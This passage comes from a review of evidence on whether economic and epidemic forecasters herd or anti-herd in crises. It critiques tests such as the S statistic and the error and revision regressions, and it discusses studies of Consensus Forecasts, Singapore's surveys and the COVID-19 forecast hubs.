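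In the exchange-rate forecasts that Allayioti and Garratt studied, revision tests signalled herding in nearly nine out of ten cases with the current consensus but in under half with the lagged one. For the same forecasters, tests based on errors mostly found either anti-herding or no evidence of bias in either direction, and S was above 0.5, which indicates anti-herding, for about 77% of them.

### Noise and slow updating

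Clements (2018), in *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?*, explains how forecasters who ignore one another can appear to anti-herd in a test of their errors and to herd in a test of their revisions. Suppose the consensus and a forecaster's best estimate are both 2%, but she publishes 2.5% because of a quirk in her method that month. The outcome will be 2% on average, so she tends to overshoot on the side away from the consensus, and the error test indicates anti-herding. The next month the quirk is gone and she publishes 2%, which moves her towards the consensus, so the revision test indicates herding.

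Clements uses "noise" for anything that makes forecasts differ without making them more accurate. Besides careless mistakes, noise can arise because forecasters weigh their information badly, use different models or hold different beliefs about long-run growth. Some may also think it worse to forecast too high, and others too low. None of these sources of noise involves reacting to the consensus.

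In his model, each period's growth is a fraction ρ of the last period's plus a new shock. Forecasters know the last figure and receive a private signal about the next shock. Let *v* be the variance of the shocks, *n* the variance of the noise and *w* the weight that the signal deserves. With the lagged consensus, and with errors measured as forecast minus outcome, the slope in the error test is

*n* / (*v*(*w* + (1 − *w*)²ρ²) + *n*),

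and the slope in the revision test is

−*n* / (ρ²*v*(*w* + (1 − *w*)²ρ²) + *n*).

Without noise, both are zero, as they should be. With noise, the first is always positive, which suggests anti-herding, and the second is always negative, which suggests herding. The table gives both for ρ = 0.5 and *w* = 0.5.

| Conditions | Standard deviation of shocks | Standard deviation of noise | Error test | Revision test |
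|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 | 0.5 | 0.31 | −0.64 |
| Larger shocks | 4 | 0.5 | 0.03 | −0.10 |
| Larger shocks and more noise | 4 | 2 | 0.31 | −0.64 |

If a crisis brings larger shocks but no more noise, both false signals shrink. A researcher using the error test would see less anti-herding and might conclude that forecasters had begun to herd, while one using the revision test on the same forecasters would see less herding and might conclude the opposite. If the lack of precedent also leads forecasters to adopt a wider variety of bad models, noise increases, and the false signals could shrink or grow.

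Slow updating can also look like herding. In one group of theories, forecasters revise only from time to time. Someone who last updated in January may still be forecasting 3% in March, when her colleagues have cut to 1%. When she looks at the data in April, she also cuts to 1%. She appears to be following the others, but she is responding to the same news later.

In another group, everyone updates regularly but sees only noisy signals of the economy, including its past. A forecaster who relies on her own signals then differs from the consensus partly because of her past errors. Her forecast tends to overshoot in the direction of that difference, then moves back toward the consensus as new signals correct the errors. Clements shows that this also looks like anti-herding in the error test and herding in the revision test. The theory assumes that she ignores the published consensus, even though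 using it would make her forecasts more accurate.

Clements then applied the tests to forecasts of US inflation and output growth in the Philadelphia survey for 1981 to 2013. He ran them separately for each of about 150 forecasters with at least ten pairs of forecasts, and mainly used the lagged consensus. One test, adapted from the method of Gallo and colleagues, checks whether the weights on a forecaster's own previous forecast and on the older consensus add up to one. In his model, noise doesn't affect the result of this test. The ranges in the table cover the different forecast horizons.

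| Result | Share of forecasters, inflation | Share of forecasters, growth |
|---|---|---|
| Revision test signals herding | 57–67% | 34–59% |
| Error test signals anti-herding | 58–66% | 30–58% |
| S above 0.5 | 82–85% | 71–80% |
| Weights do not add up to one | 17–18% | 13–20% |

Noise would produce this pattern, and Clements concludes that the evidence for either herding or anti-herding is "far from compelling". Blurred signals would produce much the same pattern. His results changed little when he required at least 30 pairs of forecasts from each person, or when he allowed for the spread of forecasts. He takes the second result as a sign that uncertainty had no measurable effect on apparent herding, but it is weak evidence about crises because the spread is a poor measure of uncertainty.

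But his results don't show that forecasters were honest, because testing whether the weights add up to one can't detect the simplest kind of herding. Suppose a forecaster each quarter moves her forecast 25% of the way from her own estimate to the old consensus. Her weights are 0.75 on her estimate and 0.25 on the consensus, which add up to one, so she passes the test.

Noise can also keep S from detecting herding. Suppose best estimates typically lie one point from the old consensus, forecasters move their forecasts a quarter of the way back toward it, and noise typically shifts the published numbers by 0.43 points. The two effects cancel out, and S is 0.5. Then a crisis doubles the typical distance to two points, and the best estimates miss the outcome by two points. If forecasters still move a quarter of the way back and the noise is unchanged, S drops to about 0.45. Herding seems to begin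 with the crisis, although forecasters were herding in the same proportion before it. Even a genuine S below 0.5 in a crisis is therefore better evidence that forecasters are herding than that they are herding more than before.

The choice of test may also have influenced whether studies found herding. Clements lists 20 studies of economic and business forecasters. Six of the seven published before 2004 reported some form of herding. Of the 13 published from 2009 onwards, only one reported herding alone, and most reported anti-herding. Several of these later studies used the S statistic, so the change may reflect the new test more than any change in forecasters.

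### Small disagreement beside large errors

A simpler argument compares the size of forecasters' errors with how much they disagree. In *Experts' earning forecasts*, Guedj and Bouchaud (2004) studied forecasts of company earnings in the US, Europe, the UK and Japan from 1987 to 2004. About 11 analysts covered a typical American company. The error of their average forecast was three to ten times the spread of their individual forecasts.

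Guedj and Bouchaud argue that honest analysts' forecasts would differ from each other about as much as they differ from the outcome. They find that the errors are much larger than the disagreement, a gap that they write "can only be explained by a copy-cat mechanism". They measure herding by the ratio of error to disagreement and conclude that analysts herd less in the eurozone than in the US.

A shared surprise has the same effect. Suppose 11 analysts study a company independently and expect earnings of about $1.00 a share, with a typical disagreement of five cents. Then a fire closes its main factory, and the company earns 50 cents a share. Their average is wrong by 50 cents, ten times their disagreement, although nobody copied anyone. Their forecasts differed only because they had different information, and none of them had any information about the fire.

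Under the weighting rule, if honest forecasters share a public expectation with precision *p* and have independent private signals with precision *q*, the typical error of a large group's average is √(*p* / *q*) times their disagreement. A ratio of three means that the public expectation is nine times as precise as a private signal, which is plausible for analysts who learn most of what they know from the same company reports. A ratio of ten would require it to be a hundred times as precise, which is harder to believe. But the rule assumes that forecasters know how good the public information is. If a company's guidance misleads them all, the ratio can be even higher without any copying.

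Forecasts can have large errors and a small spread even when forecasters anti-herd. If each of the 11 analysts had doubled their distance from the average to stand out, they would have disagreed by ten cents, and the error would still have been five times that amount.

The spread of forecasts gives some warning of error. Among large American companies, Guedj and Bouchaud found a correlation of 0.46 between analysts' disagreement and the size of their error. But the ratio of error to spread is a particularly bad guide to whether herding increases when there is no precedent. An unprecedented event is likely to surprise everyone at once, which raises the error without necessarily widening the spread beforehand. By this measure, forecasters would seem to herd more in almost any crisis they failed to foresee.

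## Economic forecasters in recessions, financial crises and the pandemic

The most direct test of whether economic forecasters herd more in bad times uses Consensus Forecasts, a monthly poll that publishes each participant's numbers by name. Rülke and colleagues collected 226,851 growth forecasts that 1,604 forecasters in 45 countries made through December 2011. They calculated the S statistic for each country and checked whether it changed in crises. It was about 0.57 in calm conditions, which indicates mild anti-herding, and fell by about 0.07 for each kind of crisis a country was in.

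### Forty-five countries

Forecasters mostly anti-herded in rich countries. In Latin America and eastern Europe, the average was close to the neutral value of 0.5. The table groups the country results by region and gives each country equal weight.

| Region | Countries | Average S, this year's growth | Average S, next year's growth | Lowest and highest S, this year's growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
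| Western Europe, the US, Canada, Japan, Australia and New Zealand | 14 | 0.54 | 0.56 | Canada 0.50, Japan 0.60 |
| Rest of Asia | 10 | 0.53 | 0.56 | Philippines 0.50, Indonesia 0.58 |
| Latin America | 7 | 0.49 | 0.51 | Mexico 0.46, Chile 0.53 |
| Eastern Europe and Turkey | 14 | 0.50 | 0.52 | Estonia 0.43, Bulgaria 0.66 |

Rülke and colleagues found herding in nine countries, including Argentina, Mexico, Turkey and the three Baltic states. Income per head did not explain the pattern, so they suspected that a history of crises did.

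To test this, they recalculated S for each country over rolling one-year windows and compared it with three measures of trouble. The first, based on work by the economists Reinhart and Rogoff, counted how many of six kinds of crisis a country was in: a banking crisis, a currency crash, default on domestic debt, default on foreign debt, an inflation crisis or a stock market crash. The second was whether the country was in recession, meaning two quarters in a row of falling output. The third was how much forecasters revised their forecasts of a given year's growth over the 24 months in which they made them.

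| Measure of trouble | Estimated change in S | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One more kind of crisis | −0.074 | 0.03 |
| One more unit of forecast revisions | −0.054 | 0.02 |
| Recession | −0.048 | 0.08 |

The recession estimate is not statistically significant, but it is almost as large as the estimate for revisions, so the data are too imprecise to rule out an effect of recessions.

By these figures, S falls from 0.574 to 0.50 with one kind of crisis and to about 0.43 with two, which would be herding. When Rülke and colleagues compared each country only with itself, the effect of one more kind of crisis grew to −0.096. But the number of kinds of crisis explains only about 1% of the variation in S.

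The 2012 paper concluded that forecasters tend to herd when uncertainty is high. The published version, *Herding behavior of business cycle forecasters* (Rülke, Silgoner and Wörz, 2016), reported only "some evidence for a reduced level of anti-herding". The difference matters to anyone who uses the forecasts, because herding moves a forecast away from the forecaster's best estimate, while reducing anti-herding, the exaggeration of differences from other forecasters, moves it closer.

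Even the weaker claim is uncertain, because S moves towards 0.5 when errors grow. If forecasters exaggerated by the same amount in a crisis as before, but their typical errors doubled, an S of 0.574 would fall to 0.537. That drop is half the estimated effect of one kind of crisis. If growth also fell outside the whole range of forecasts in half of the surveys, S would be about 0.52. Most of the drop to 0.50 could therefore happen without any change in forecasters' behaviour.

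The better evidence for herding comes from episodes in which S fell significantly below 0.5. Rülke and colleagues point to Russia in 1998–99, Argentina in 2000–03, Mexico in 1994–96 and Turkey in 1999–2001. But a one-year window covers very few growth outcomes, even if it contains many forecasts. In January 1999, forecasts of Russia's growth that year ranged from −11% to −3%, but the economy grew. The 1998 collapse had surprised forecasters in the other direction. Those two surprises alone could explain Russia's low S.

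Infrequent updating may also keep forecasts close to the consensus. Rülke and colleagues cite a European Central Bank questionnaire in which about 60% of the panel said they updated their growth forecasts once a quarter or less often. A forecaster who has to give a number every month may stay close to the last published consensus until she next runs her model. This could matter more in a crisis, when a two-month-old forecast is badly out of date.

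The crisis tally also measures turmoil rather than novelty. Argentina and Turkey had been through repeated crises, so their forecasters had more precedents for a crisis than British forecasters had in 2008. If a lack of precedent caused herding, S should have fallen most where crises were rare. Rülke and colleagues instead found the pattern "to a lesser extent" in industrial countries during the global financial crisis. Satopää and colleagues also estimated less herding during that crisis.

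### Inflation, house prices and currencies

Studies of single countries and markets disagree about the direction of the effect. The clearest switch between herding and anti-herding appears in *Inflation forecasts and forecaster herding* (Pierdzioch, Reid and Gupta, 2016), which found strong herding among forecasters of South African inflation when inflation was volatile and anti-herding when it was stable.

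The estimated strength of the herding depends on what the forecasters are assumed to have seen. Pierdzioch and colleagues found strong herding when they assumed that each forecaster knew only other people's past forecasts. They found weaker herding when they picked some forecasters at random and assumed that these had submitted late enough to see what others had just predicted. Random selection can't show who really submitted late, so the true strength of the effect remains unclear.

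An Israeli survey of firms avoids this problem because the organisers control what they tell participants about the consensus. *Do forecasters really care about consensus?* (2021) reports that these firms anti-herded when they forecast inflation, and did so most when inflation was high, which is usually also when it is volatile. The paper suggests that high inflation makes firms pay more attention and overreact to the consensus. Unlike bank economists, most firms don't sell forecasts and have little reputation as forecasters to protect, which may explain the difference from the South African panel.

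The American housing crash is a better test of novelty, since a nationwide fall in property values had little precedent. *House Price Forecasts in Times of Crisis* (Pierdzioch, Rülke and Stadtmann, 2012) used the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey from August 2006 to December 2010. It kept the 55 forecasters who answered every time, which gave 2,640 forecasts of each kind. All four values of S indicated anti-herding. The table adds the share of forecasts that turned out too high, calculated from the paper's published counts.

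| Forecast | S | Share of forecasts that were too high |
|---|---|---|
| House prices, this year | 0.82 | 56% |
| House prices, next year | 0.68 | 58% |
| New homes started, this year | 0.63 | 80% |
| New homes started, next year | 0.53 | 74% |

S was highest where forecasts were split fairly evenly between too high and too low. It was lower for housing starts, where most of the panel forecast too high. Pierdzioch and colleagues describe anti-herding as weaker for next year's housing starts, but a surprise shared by most forecasters would also pull S towards 0.5.

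An S of 0.82 is hard to reconcile with herding, but it doesn't prove that the forecasters exaggerated on purpose. Noise can also raise S, and the forecasters disagreed widely about house prices. The reported standard error of about 0.01 treats the forecasts as independent, although they concern only about five yearly outcomes for each series. The survey included housing only from August 2006, so it has no earlier housing forecasts to show whether the crash made anti-herding stronger or weaker.

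Exchange-rate forecasts have a much longer record. Allayioti and Garratt found that forecasts spread out markedly in 2008 for every currency with data for that year, and did so again for sterling around the 2016 Brexit referendum.

For most measures of uncertainty, the figures support their conclusion that uncertainty explains little of the herding or anti-herding. At the three-month horizon, for example, the test based on errors indicated anti-herding for 53% of forecasters when the regression included no measure of uncertainty, and for 56% when it included macroeconomic uncertainty. But adding global policy uncertainty or the forecast uncertainty for each currency raised the share of forecasters who seemed to herd from 1–2% to between 15% and 21%, depending on the horizon, though forecasters who seemed to anti-herd still outnumbered them.

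The method also makes Allayioti and Garratt's currency study weaker evidence against herding in crises than its number of uncertainty measures suggests. They add each measure as a separate term, so they still estimate only one slope for each forecaster, averaged over all her months. Suppose a forecaster anti-herds with a slope of 0.5 in nine months out of ten and herds with a slope of −0.5 in the tenth, when markets are in crisis. If her distance from the consensus varies equally in both kinds of month and averages zero, the regression gives a slope of about 0.4 with or without a term for the crisis. To detect the switch, the regression would have to let the slope itself change with uncertainty.

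### Disagreement in recessions and in the inflation surge

Forecasters usually disagree more about growth in bad times, although stronger herding might be expected to make them agree more. Conrad and Lahiri (2024), in *Heterogeneous Expectations among Professional Forecasters*, review several studies in which disagreement about future growth rises when growth is weak. Rülke and colleagues report that in February 2009, forecasts of that year's growth ranged from −3.1% to 2.1% for the United States and from −3.5% to 2.5% for the United Kingdom.

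The wider spread of forecasts does not rule out more herding, but it suggests that any herding was outweighed by other influences that made forecasts diverge. Forecasts may have diverged partly because forecasters start from different beliefs about how the economy works. Conrad and Lahiri cite evidence that people rely more on such beliefs in a crisis.

Forecasters may also differ in which mistakes they fear. Suppose one dislikes forecasting too high and another dislikes forecasting too low, so the first lowers her forecast and the second raises hers by 0.1 points for every unit of variance in the outcome. If the typical error is one point, their forecasts will be 0.2 points apart even when they hold the same beliefs. If the typical error doubles to two points, the variance quadruples and the gap grows to 0.8 points.

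The kind of uncertainty also seems to matter. In *Uncertainty and macroeconomic forecasts*, Qiu, Deschamps and Liu (2024) studied forecasts of four economic variables in a Bloomberg survey. Forecasters disagreed more and were less accurate when macroeconomic uncertainty, used in the study as a measure of task complexity, was higher. When financial uncertainty was higher, they disagreed less and were more accurate. Qiu, Deschamps and Liu suggest that forecasters stick to the consensus when financial uncertainty is high to avoid large errors.

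Herding in the narrow sense doesn't easily explain the gain in accuracy. If a forecaster's best estimate has a typical error of one point, shading it by half a point in either direction raises the error to about 1.12, so a forecaster who begins to herd should become less accurate. A forecaster who used to exaggerate and now publishes her best estimate would move closer to the consensus and also become more accurate. The results for financial uncertainty therefore fit the 2012 reading of the 45-country data less well than the 2016 reading, in which forecasters anti-herd less. They would also fit if forecasters honestly reported their best estimates but learned more from one another, or if the economy was easier to predict in those periods.

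Of the two kinds of uncertainty, macroeconomic uncertainty is probably closer to a lack of precedent, because a complex task is one where the old models no longer work. If so, a new regime should make forecasters disagree more. But both kinds were high in the autumn of 2008, and their separate effects don't show which was stronger at the time.

The surge in inflation in 2021 and 2022 made forecasters disagree more. Conrad and Lahiri studied eurozone inflation forecasts from a survey of banks and insurers by ZEW, a German research institute. Forecasters normally agree more about a year's inflation as the end of the year approaches, because they already know most of it. In 2021 and 2022, disagreement about the current year instead grew almost in parallel with inflation and peaked in November.

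Chocobar (2026), in *Measuring and Explaining Deviations from Rational Expectations*, found something similar in US inflation forecasts by 22 Consensus Forecasts participants between January 2010 and June 2022. The forecasts moved closer together until about 2019, then spread out in the pandemic and again in the inflation surge. Chocobar concludes that herding weakened, but her herding index is just the spread of the forecasts, so it can't distinguish less copying from more varied information.

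Chocobar also draws a network that links forecasters whose predictions follow similar patterns. It uses cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. This measure works poorly on raw inflation forecasts because any two lists of similar positive numbers score highly. For example, forecasts of 2, 2 and 3% in three successive months and forecasts of 3, 2 and 2% score 0.94, well above Chocobar's threshold of 0.75, even though one forecaster raised her forecast and the other cut hers.

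A second version of the network first removes the part of each forecast that growth forecasts, interest rates, current inflation, policy uncertainty and geopolitical risk can explain. This network broke up during the pandemic. That result is more informative than the first version's, but forecasters who remain linked could still be using the same model or reading the same report rather than copying each other. Neither inflation study covers the American tariff increases of 2025, and the currency data end in December 2024.

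### Following official forecasts

In a crisis, a forecaster may pay more attention to the government or the central bank than to her colleagues. Singapore is a good place to look for this because its central bank polls twenty to thirty private forecasters each quarter, and the government publishes its own growth forecast as a range. About half of the private growth forecasts fell outside the official range in the financial crisis of 2008–09, but hardly any did in 2020 and 2021.

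How strongly the contrast suggests deference depends on how wide the official ranges were. Suppose private forecasts are spread around the middle of the official range with a standard deviation of one point, and forecasters ignore the range. About 62% of forecasts would fall outside a range one point wide, 32% outside a two-point range and 13% outside a three-point range. The usual test is whether the share outside the range differs from one half, but independent forecasts have no general reason to fall outside a range half the time.

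Official forecast ranges were wide at the start of the pandemic. According to *Singapore’s Pandemic Preparedness*, an overview of the first wave, the trade ministry's forecast for 2020 growth was −4% to −1% by March 2020. Many independent forecasters could have fallen inside that three-point range. The comparison with 2008–09 is fair only if the official ranges then were about as wide relative to the spread of private opinion.

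Forecasters who followed the government may also have been giving their honest views. In a pandemic, officials decide when shops close and how much support firms receive, so they know things about growth that a bank economist doesn't. Singapore's private forecasters made smaller errors about growth in 2020–21 than in 2008–09. That comparison gives no sign that staying within the government's range made their forecasts less accurate.

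A test for herding in the same survey gives no information because its result is always zero. The test subtracts the group's average from each forecast and averages the differences, and a result close to zero is taken as a sign of herding. But differences from a group's own average always add up to zero. If three forecasters predict −1%, 2% and 5%, the average is 2% and the differences are −3, 0 and 3. The pooled test would therefore indicate herding in any panel, even one whose members made their forecasts independently.

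Testing each forecaster separately avoids that problem. Slightly more than a quarter of Singapore's forecasters differed significantly from the consensus in each crisis, and the test counts everyone else as herding. However, that includes anyone who is three points above the consensus one year and three points below it the next, because their average difference is zero. Even a forecaster who is one point above the consensus and then three points above would not differ significantly, because two forecasts are too few for such a test.

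Forecasters in Singapore's survey also give probabilities for different growth rates, which show how uncertain they are. Their uncertainty jumped in 2020 to slightly above its level in the financial crisis, yet they disagreed less about the current year's growth than they had then. Forecasters would produce this pattern if they trusted the official range, but also if they reported honestly and their private information had become nearly worthless.

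### Imitation, shared models or deference to central banks

Forecasters shared large errors in 2008. Ferderer and Freedman (2016), in *Has herding undermined the collective wisdom embodied in the Blue Chip consensus?*, cite a count of 62 national recessions in 2008 and 2009, none of which the consensus forecasts had predicted late in the preceding year.

Forecasting panels in dozens of countries were wrong at the same time. A surprise common to all of them, or models that gave too little weight to banks and credit, explains this more easily than imitation within each national panel. The European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York also substantially overestimated growth during the crisis. Private forecasters who followed them would have repeated their mistakes, but might have made the same mistakes on their own.

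Ferderer and Freedman argue that forecasters had been losing their independence for decades. They studied forecasts from 1976 to 2011 in the Blue Chip newsletter, a monthly collection of American forecasts. The variance of the growth forecasts fell by more than 70%, while the consensus for 18 to 24 months ahead became less accurate. At those horizons, the consensus error tended to be larger when forecasters disagreed less.

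In this account, herding includes adopting the same models as well as imitating other forecasters. Macroeconomists had come to agree on more of their theory, and computers had made models easier to pass around. By the early 1990s, one prominent firm was sharing a personal-computer version of its model and encouraging other forecasters to start from the Blue Chip consensus. It then won the Blue Chip newsletter's accuracy award twice in three years, which would have given others more reason to follow it. Meanwhile, forecasters had less to gain by making forecasts that differed from the consensus, because the award's cash prize stayed at $5,000 and press coverage declined.

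Ferderer and Freedman admit that much of this evidence about causes is anecdotal. Their results could also arise without herding. Economic growth was unusually steady from the mid-1980s until 2007, so honest forecasters had good reason to agree, and a rare shock could then surprise them all.

Diversity also protects a consensus less in a crisis than in an ordinary year. For any group of forecasts, the squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. The table applies this to two forecasters who predict growth of 0% and 4%, a consensus of 2%.

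| Actual growth | Average squared error of the individuals | Variance of the forecasts | Squared error of the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| −2% | 20 | 4 | 16 |

When growth is 1%, the two forecasters' errors offset each other, and averaging their forecasts removes 80% of the squared error. When growth is −2%, both forecasters are too optimistic, and averaging removes only 20%. A panel would have needed members who expected a slump, not just more members who disagreed about how strong growth would be.

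A decline in anti-herding could harm the consensus even as it improves individual forecasts. Ferderer and Freedman cite research showing that averages give too much weight to information everyone shares, because it enters every forecast. If forty forecasters had independent private signals, each as precise as their shared starting belief, honest forecasters would each give that belief a weight of one half, and it would have the same weight in their average. Someone who could see all forty signals would give it a weight of only 1/41. Forecasters who exaggerate their own information push the average in the right direction, so the average loses some of that correction when a crisis makes them more careful.

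Inflation forecasters have an obvious shared baseline in the central bank's target. In the ZEW survey, the earliest forecasts for each year from 2016 to 2020 averaged close to the European Central Bank's target of just under 2%. Forecasters may have been deferring to the bank, but its target is also a sensible forecast as long as the bank usually meets it. After inflation rose sharply in 2021, forecasters no longer agreed on how much the target would restrain it.

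General evidence on how forecasters react to news counts against imitation as the main cause. A forecaster who herds should underreact to her own information. Conrad and Lahiri report that the consensus underreacts but individual forecasters often overreact, although the individual result varies with the variable and the horizon. Forecasters who see different information and trust it too much can produce both patterns without copying anyone.

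The timing of forecast revisions could help separate the explanations. Forecasters who imitate others should revise after they see the new consensus, those who defer to official projections should revise after one is published, and those who share a model should revise when new data arrive. Monthly and quarterly surveys seldom date revisions precisely enough to show this, especially in a crisis, when data, official projections and rival forecasts may all change within days.

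| Study | Regime | Test | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rülke and colleagues | Crises and recessions in 45 countries, up to 2011 | S statistic | Less anti-herding in crises, and perhaps herding; unclear in recessions | Large errors alone move S towards 0.5, and each window has few outcomes |
| Singapore's central bank survey | 2008–09 and 2020–21 | Share of forecasts outside official ranges, and distance from the consensus | Forecasts stayed within official ranges during the pandemic | The share depends on the width of the ranges, and the pooled herding test cannot fail |
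| Pierdzioch and colleagues, South Africa | Volatile and stable inflation | Bias in relation to other forecasts | Herding when inflation was volatile, anti-herding when it was stable | Depends on what forecasters are assumed to have seen |
| *Do forecasters really care about consensus?* | Higher and lower inflation in Israel | Response to a consensus that the survey controls | Anti-herding, weaker as inflation fell | Covers firms, most of which do not sell forecasts |
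| Pierdzioch and colleagues, US housing | The crash of 2006–10 | S statistic | Anti-herding | About five yearly outcomes and no calm period for comparison |
| Allayioti and Garratt | Nine currencies up to 2024 | Errors, revisions and S | Mostly anti-herding or no bias; most uncertainty measures change little | Does not let the tendency to herd vary with uncertainty |
| Qiu and colleagues | Macroeconomic and financial uncertainty | Disagreement and accuracy | More disagreement with macroeconomic uncertainty, less with financial uncertainty | Disagreement is not a measure of herding |
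| Conrad and Lahiri | Downturns and the inflation surge of 2021–22 | Disagreement | Rose in both | Herding can increase while forecasts spread out |
| Chocobar | The pandemic and the inflation surge | Spread and similarity of forecasts | Forecasts moved apart | Treats similarity as herding |
| Ferderer and Freedman | US growth, 1976–2011 | Disagreement compared with consensus errors | Less disagreement, and worse forecasts at long range | Steady growth followed by a rare shock could look the same |

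## Forecasts of the COVID-19 epidemic

The COVID-19 pandemic offers an unusually good chance to study forecasters who have no precedent. Epidemiologists had little evidence to work from in early 2020, but within months dozens of teams were publishing weekly forecasts. In an epidemic, health departments publish new counts every week, often for dozens of places, so researchers can compare forecasts with many more outcomes than the few growth figures available from a recession.

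A brief search found no study that tests epidemic forecasters for herding in the narrow sense. The available evidence concerns how accurate and confident the forecasters were, and how similar their errors were.

### American modellers in the first months

In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) surveyed American infectious disease modellers every week from mid-February to mid-May 2020. Forty-one people took part, and 15 to 22 answered each of the 13 surveys. They gave ranges or probabilities, which McAndrew and Reich averaged into one forecast.

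Participants could easily have followed one another, because the organisers released the combined results every week and, from 9 March, gave feedback on earlier predictions. *COVID19 expert survey*, the project's online archive, also lists press coverage from the fifth survey onwards. But participants had little reputation at stake, because the organisers named regular participants without revealing who had given which answer.

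Between 16 March and 4 May, five rounds of the survey collected forecasts of how many Americans would die of COVID-19 by the end of 2020. The middle of the combined forecast varied from 150,000 to just over 250,000, and the eventual count was 336,802. All five ranges included that number, but they were very wide, with one starting at 6,000 deaths and another reaching 1.7 million.

The modellers do not seem to have deferred to the most prominent forecast. In late March, a computer model used by the federal government predicted 81,000 deaths, while the survey's combined forecast gave a 46% chance of more than 250,000.

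The surveyed modellers seem more likely to have followed others when estimating undetected infections. Between March and late April, the survey's median estimate was that testing had found 6% to 16% of infections, in line with the computer models of the time. McAndrew and Reich suggest that participants may have relied on those models. Some later studies put the share as low as 0.1%. But the agreement could also have arisen because the modellers and the computer models depended on the same sparse testing, and nobody could observe the true number of infections to correct them.

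The combined forecast of the number of confirmed cases at the end of each week was on average 51% too low in the first four surveys and 2.5% too high in the other nine. McAndrew and Reich note that the improvement followed the start of feedback, but the task had also become easier. If total cases quadruple in a week and forecasters expect them to double, the forecast is 50% too low. If the total grows by only 10%, even a forecast of no new cases is only 9% too low.

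In the first five surveys, the typical participant's case forecast scored worse than an uninformed forecast that spread its probability evenly between the lowest and highest values anyone had suggested. Participants were too sure of their own ranges, and many dismissed possibilities that others in the group had included. This fits overconfident people with different views better than a group repeating one view.

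### British experts and the public

For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) put four questions to 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public, nearly all between 7 and 12 April 2020. They recruited the experts, mainly statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians, through social media. For each question, people gave a best guess and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

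If people had judged their uncertainty well, about 25% of the ranges would have missed the outcome. The last column of the table shows the error of the experts' median forecast divided by the typical distance between an expert's forecast and that median.

| Question, for the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts' median | Experts' ranges that missed | Public's ranges that missed | Error divided by spread |
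|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 64% | 90% | 3.0 |
| UK infections | about 6.4 million | 4 million | 60% | 92% | 0.6 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections worldwide | about 4.6 | 10 | 58% | 90% | 1.1 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections in the UK | about 11.8 | 9.5 | 43% | 80% | 0.5 |

The experts did better than the public but were still badly overconfident, giving ranges that were too narrow. In the model by Satopää and colleagues, forecasters who herd publish ranges that are too wide. The experts' narrow ranges are therefore evidence against strong herding of the kind in the model, although overconfidence could have hidden a milder form.

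The last column is further evidence that a large error beside a small spread is a weak sign of copying. The ratio of error to spread would imply that the experts copied one another heavily about deaths and hardly at all about infections, though they answered both questions in the same questionnaire. The survey was also run only once, so they had no earlier round to follow.

Recchia and colleagues also looked at the American survey of 16–17 March, whose combined forecast gave an 80% chance that the country would have between 7,061 and 24,180 confirmed cases by 22 March. The count was 33,404, so the middle of the forecast was at least 28% too low. This was one of the nine later surveys, so the small average error across those surveys must partly reflect overestimates and underestimates cancelling out. By 29 March, the count was higher than the largest number that 15 of the 18 participants had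 thought possible.

### The forecast hubs

From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from many teams in a standard format and combined them. Researchers later set up similar hubs for Germany and Poland and for Europe as a whole. Most teams used computer models and gave a full set of probabilities for one to four weeks ahead.

Teams differed greatly in accuracy. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2025) summarises the results for 28 models that forecast American deaths between April 2020 and November 2021. It compares each model with a baseline that repeated the latest weekly count. The median model's error was 87% of the baseline's, the best model's was 67% and the combined forecast's was 66%. The combined forecast was only slightly more accurate than the best model, but it was useful because nobody knew in advance which model would be best.

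The combined forecast was reliable but not always the most accurate. Cramer and colleagues (2022) found in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* that its worst four-week-ahead forecasts were for early December 2020, when 15 of 26 other models beat it. Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues (2021) found that no American team beat a simple statistical benchmark one week ahead, but some did at three and four weeks. They also found that the equally weighted combination was among the best.

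The European hub opened in March 2021. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* covers its first year, when it received forecasts from 48 models for 32 countries. The combined forecast beat more than four-fifths of the individual models' scores for cases and about nine-tenths of those for deaths.

Teams had plenty of opportunity to copy one another's earlier forecasts. The American hub kept submissions in a public archive, and *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, published weekly summaries from April 2020. Teams that submitted late may also have seen some of the other teams' current forecasts.

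The forecasting teams had less obvious reason to herd. A team gets its best expected result on the hubs' main score by reporting what it believes. A team that wanted to top the rankings could still gain by submitting a forecast that differed from the others, as in a forecasting contest. A team with a weak model could improve its forecast by moving it towards the combined one, and still report what it believed.

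### Human judgement and computer models

In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) asked researchers and volunteers to forecast cases and deaths between October 2020 and March 2021. They compared the average of these human forecasts with a combination of other teams' models from the German and Polish hub. Two weeks ahead, the human forecasts' penalty score was 11% lower (better) for cases but 26% higher (worse) for deaths. Deaths follow cases after a fairly regular delay, which models seem to capture better than human judgment does.

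The web page showed all the human forecasters the same default forecast, which repeated the latest count, with a range based on recent changes. Their combined ranges were noticeably narrower than the default, so they apparently did not stay close to it out of caution. For cases two weeks ahead, their 90% ranges contained the outcome only 55% of the time.

When German cases peaked in November 2020, every method missed the turn and forecast far too many cases. The human forecasters adjusted fastest, possibly because they knew about the partial lockdown of 2 November and a change in testing rules. The combination of models adjusted most slowly.

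Bosse and colleagues also built a model that assumed each infected person would keep infecting the same number of others, and they deliberately did not adjust it from week to week. Its forecasts could not have been influenced by another team's, yet they overshot the November peak by more than those of the other methods. Forecasters can therefore all miss a turning point in the same direction without imitating each other.

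The comparison includes little data from human forecasters. Thirty-two people took part, but the median number of forecasters per target was six, and most forecast only once. The only two who took part every week were among the study's authors. In *Navigating Uncertainty*, Bosse (2024) describes a later public contest in the UK in which human forecasts were about as accurate as the European hub's combined forecast. Self-described experts did not do clearly better than others.

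### Dozens of models with similar errors

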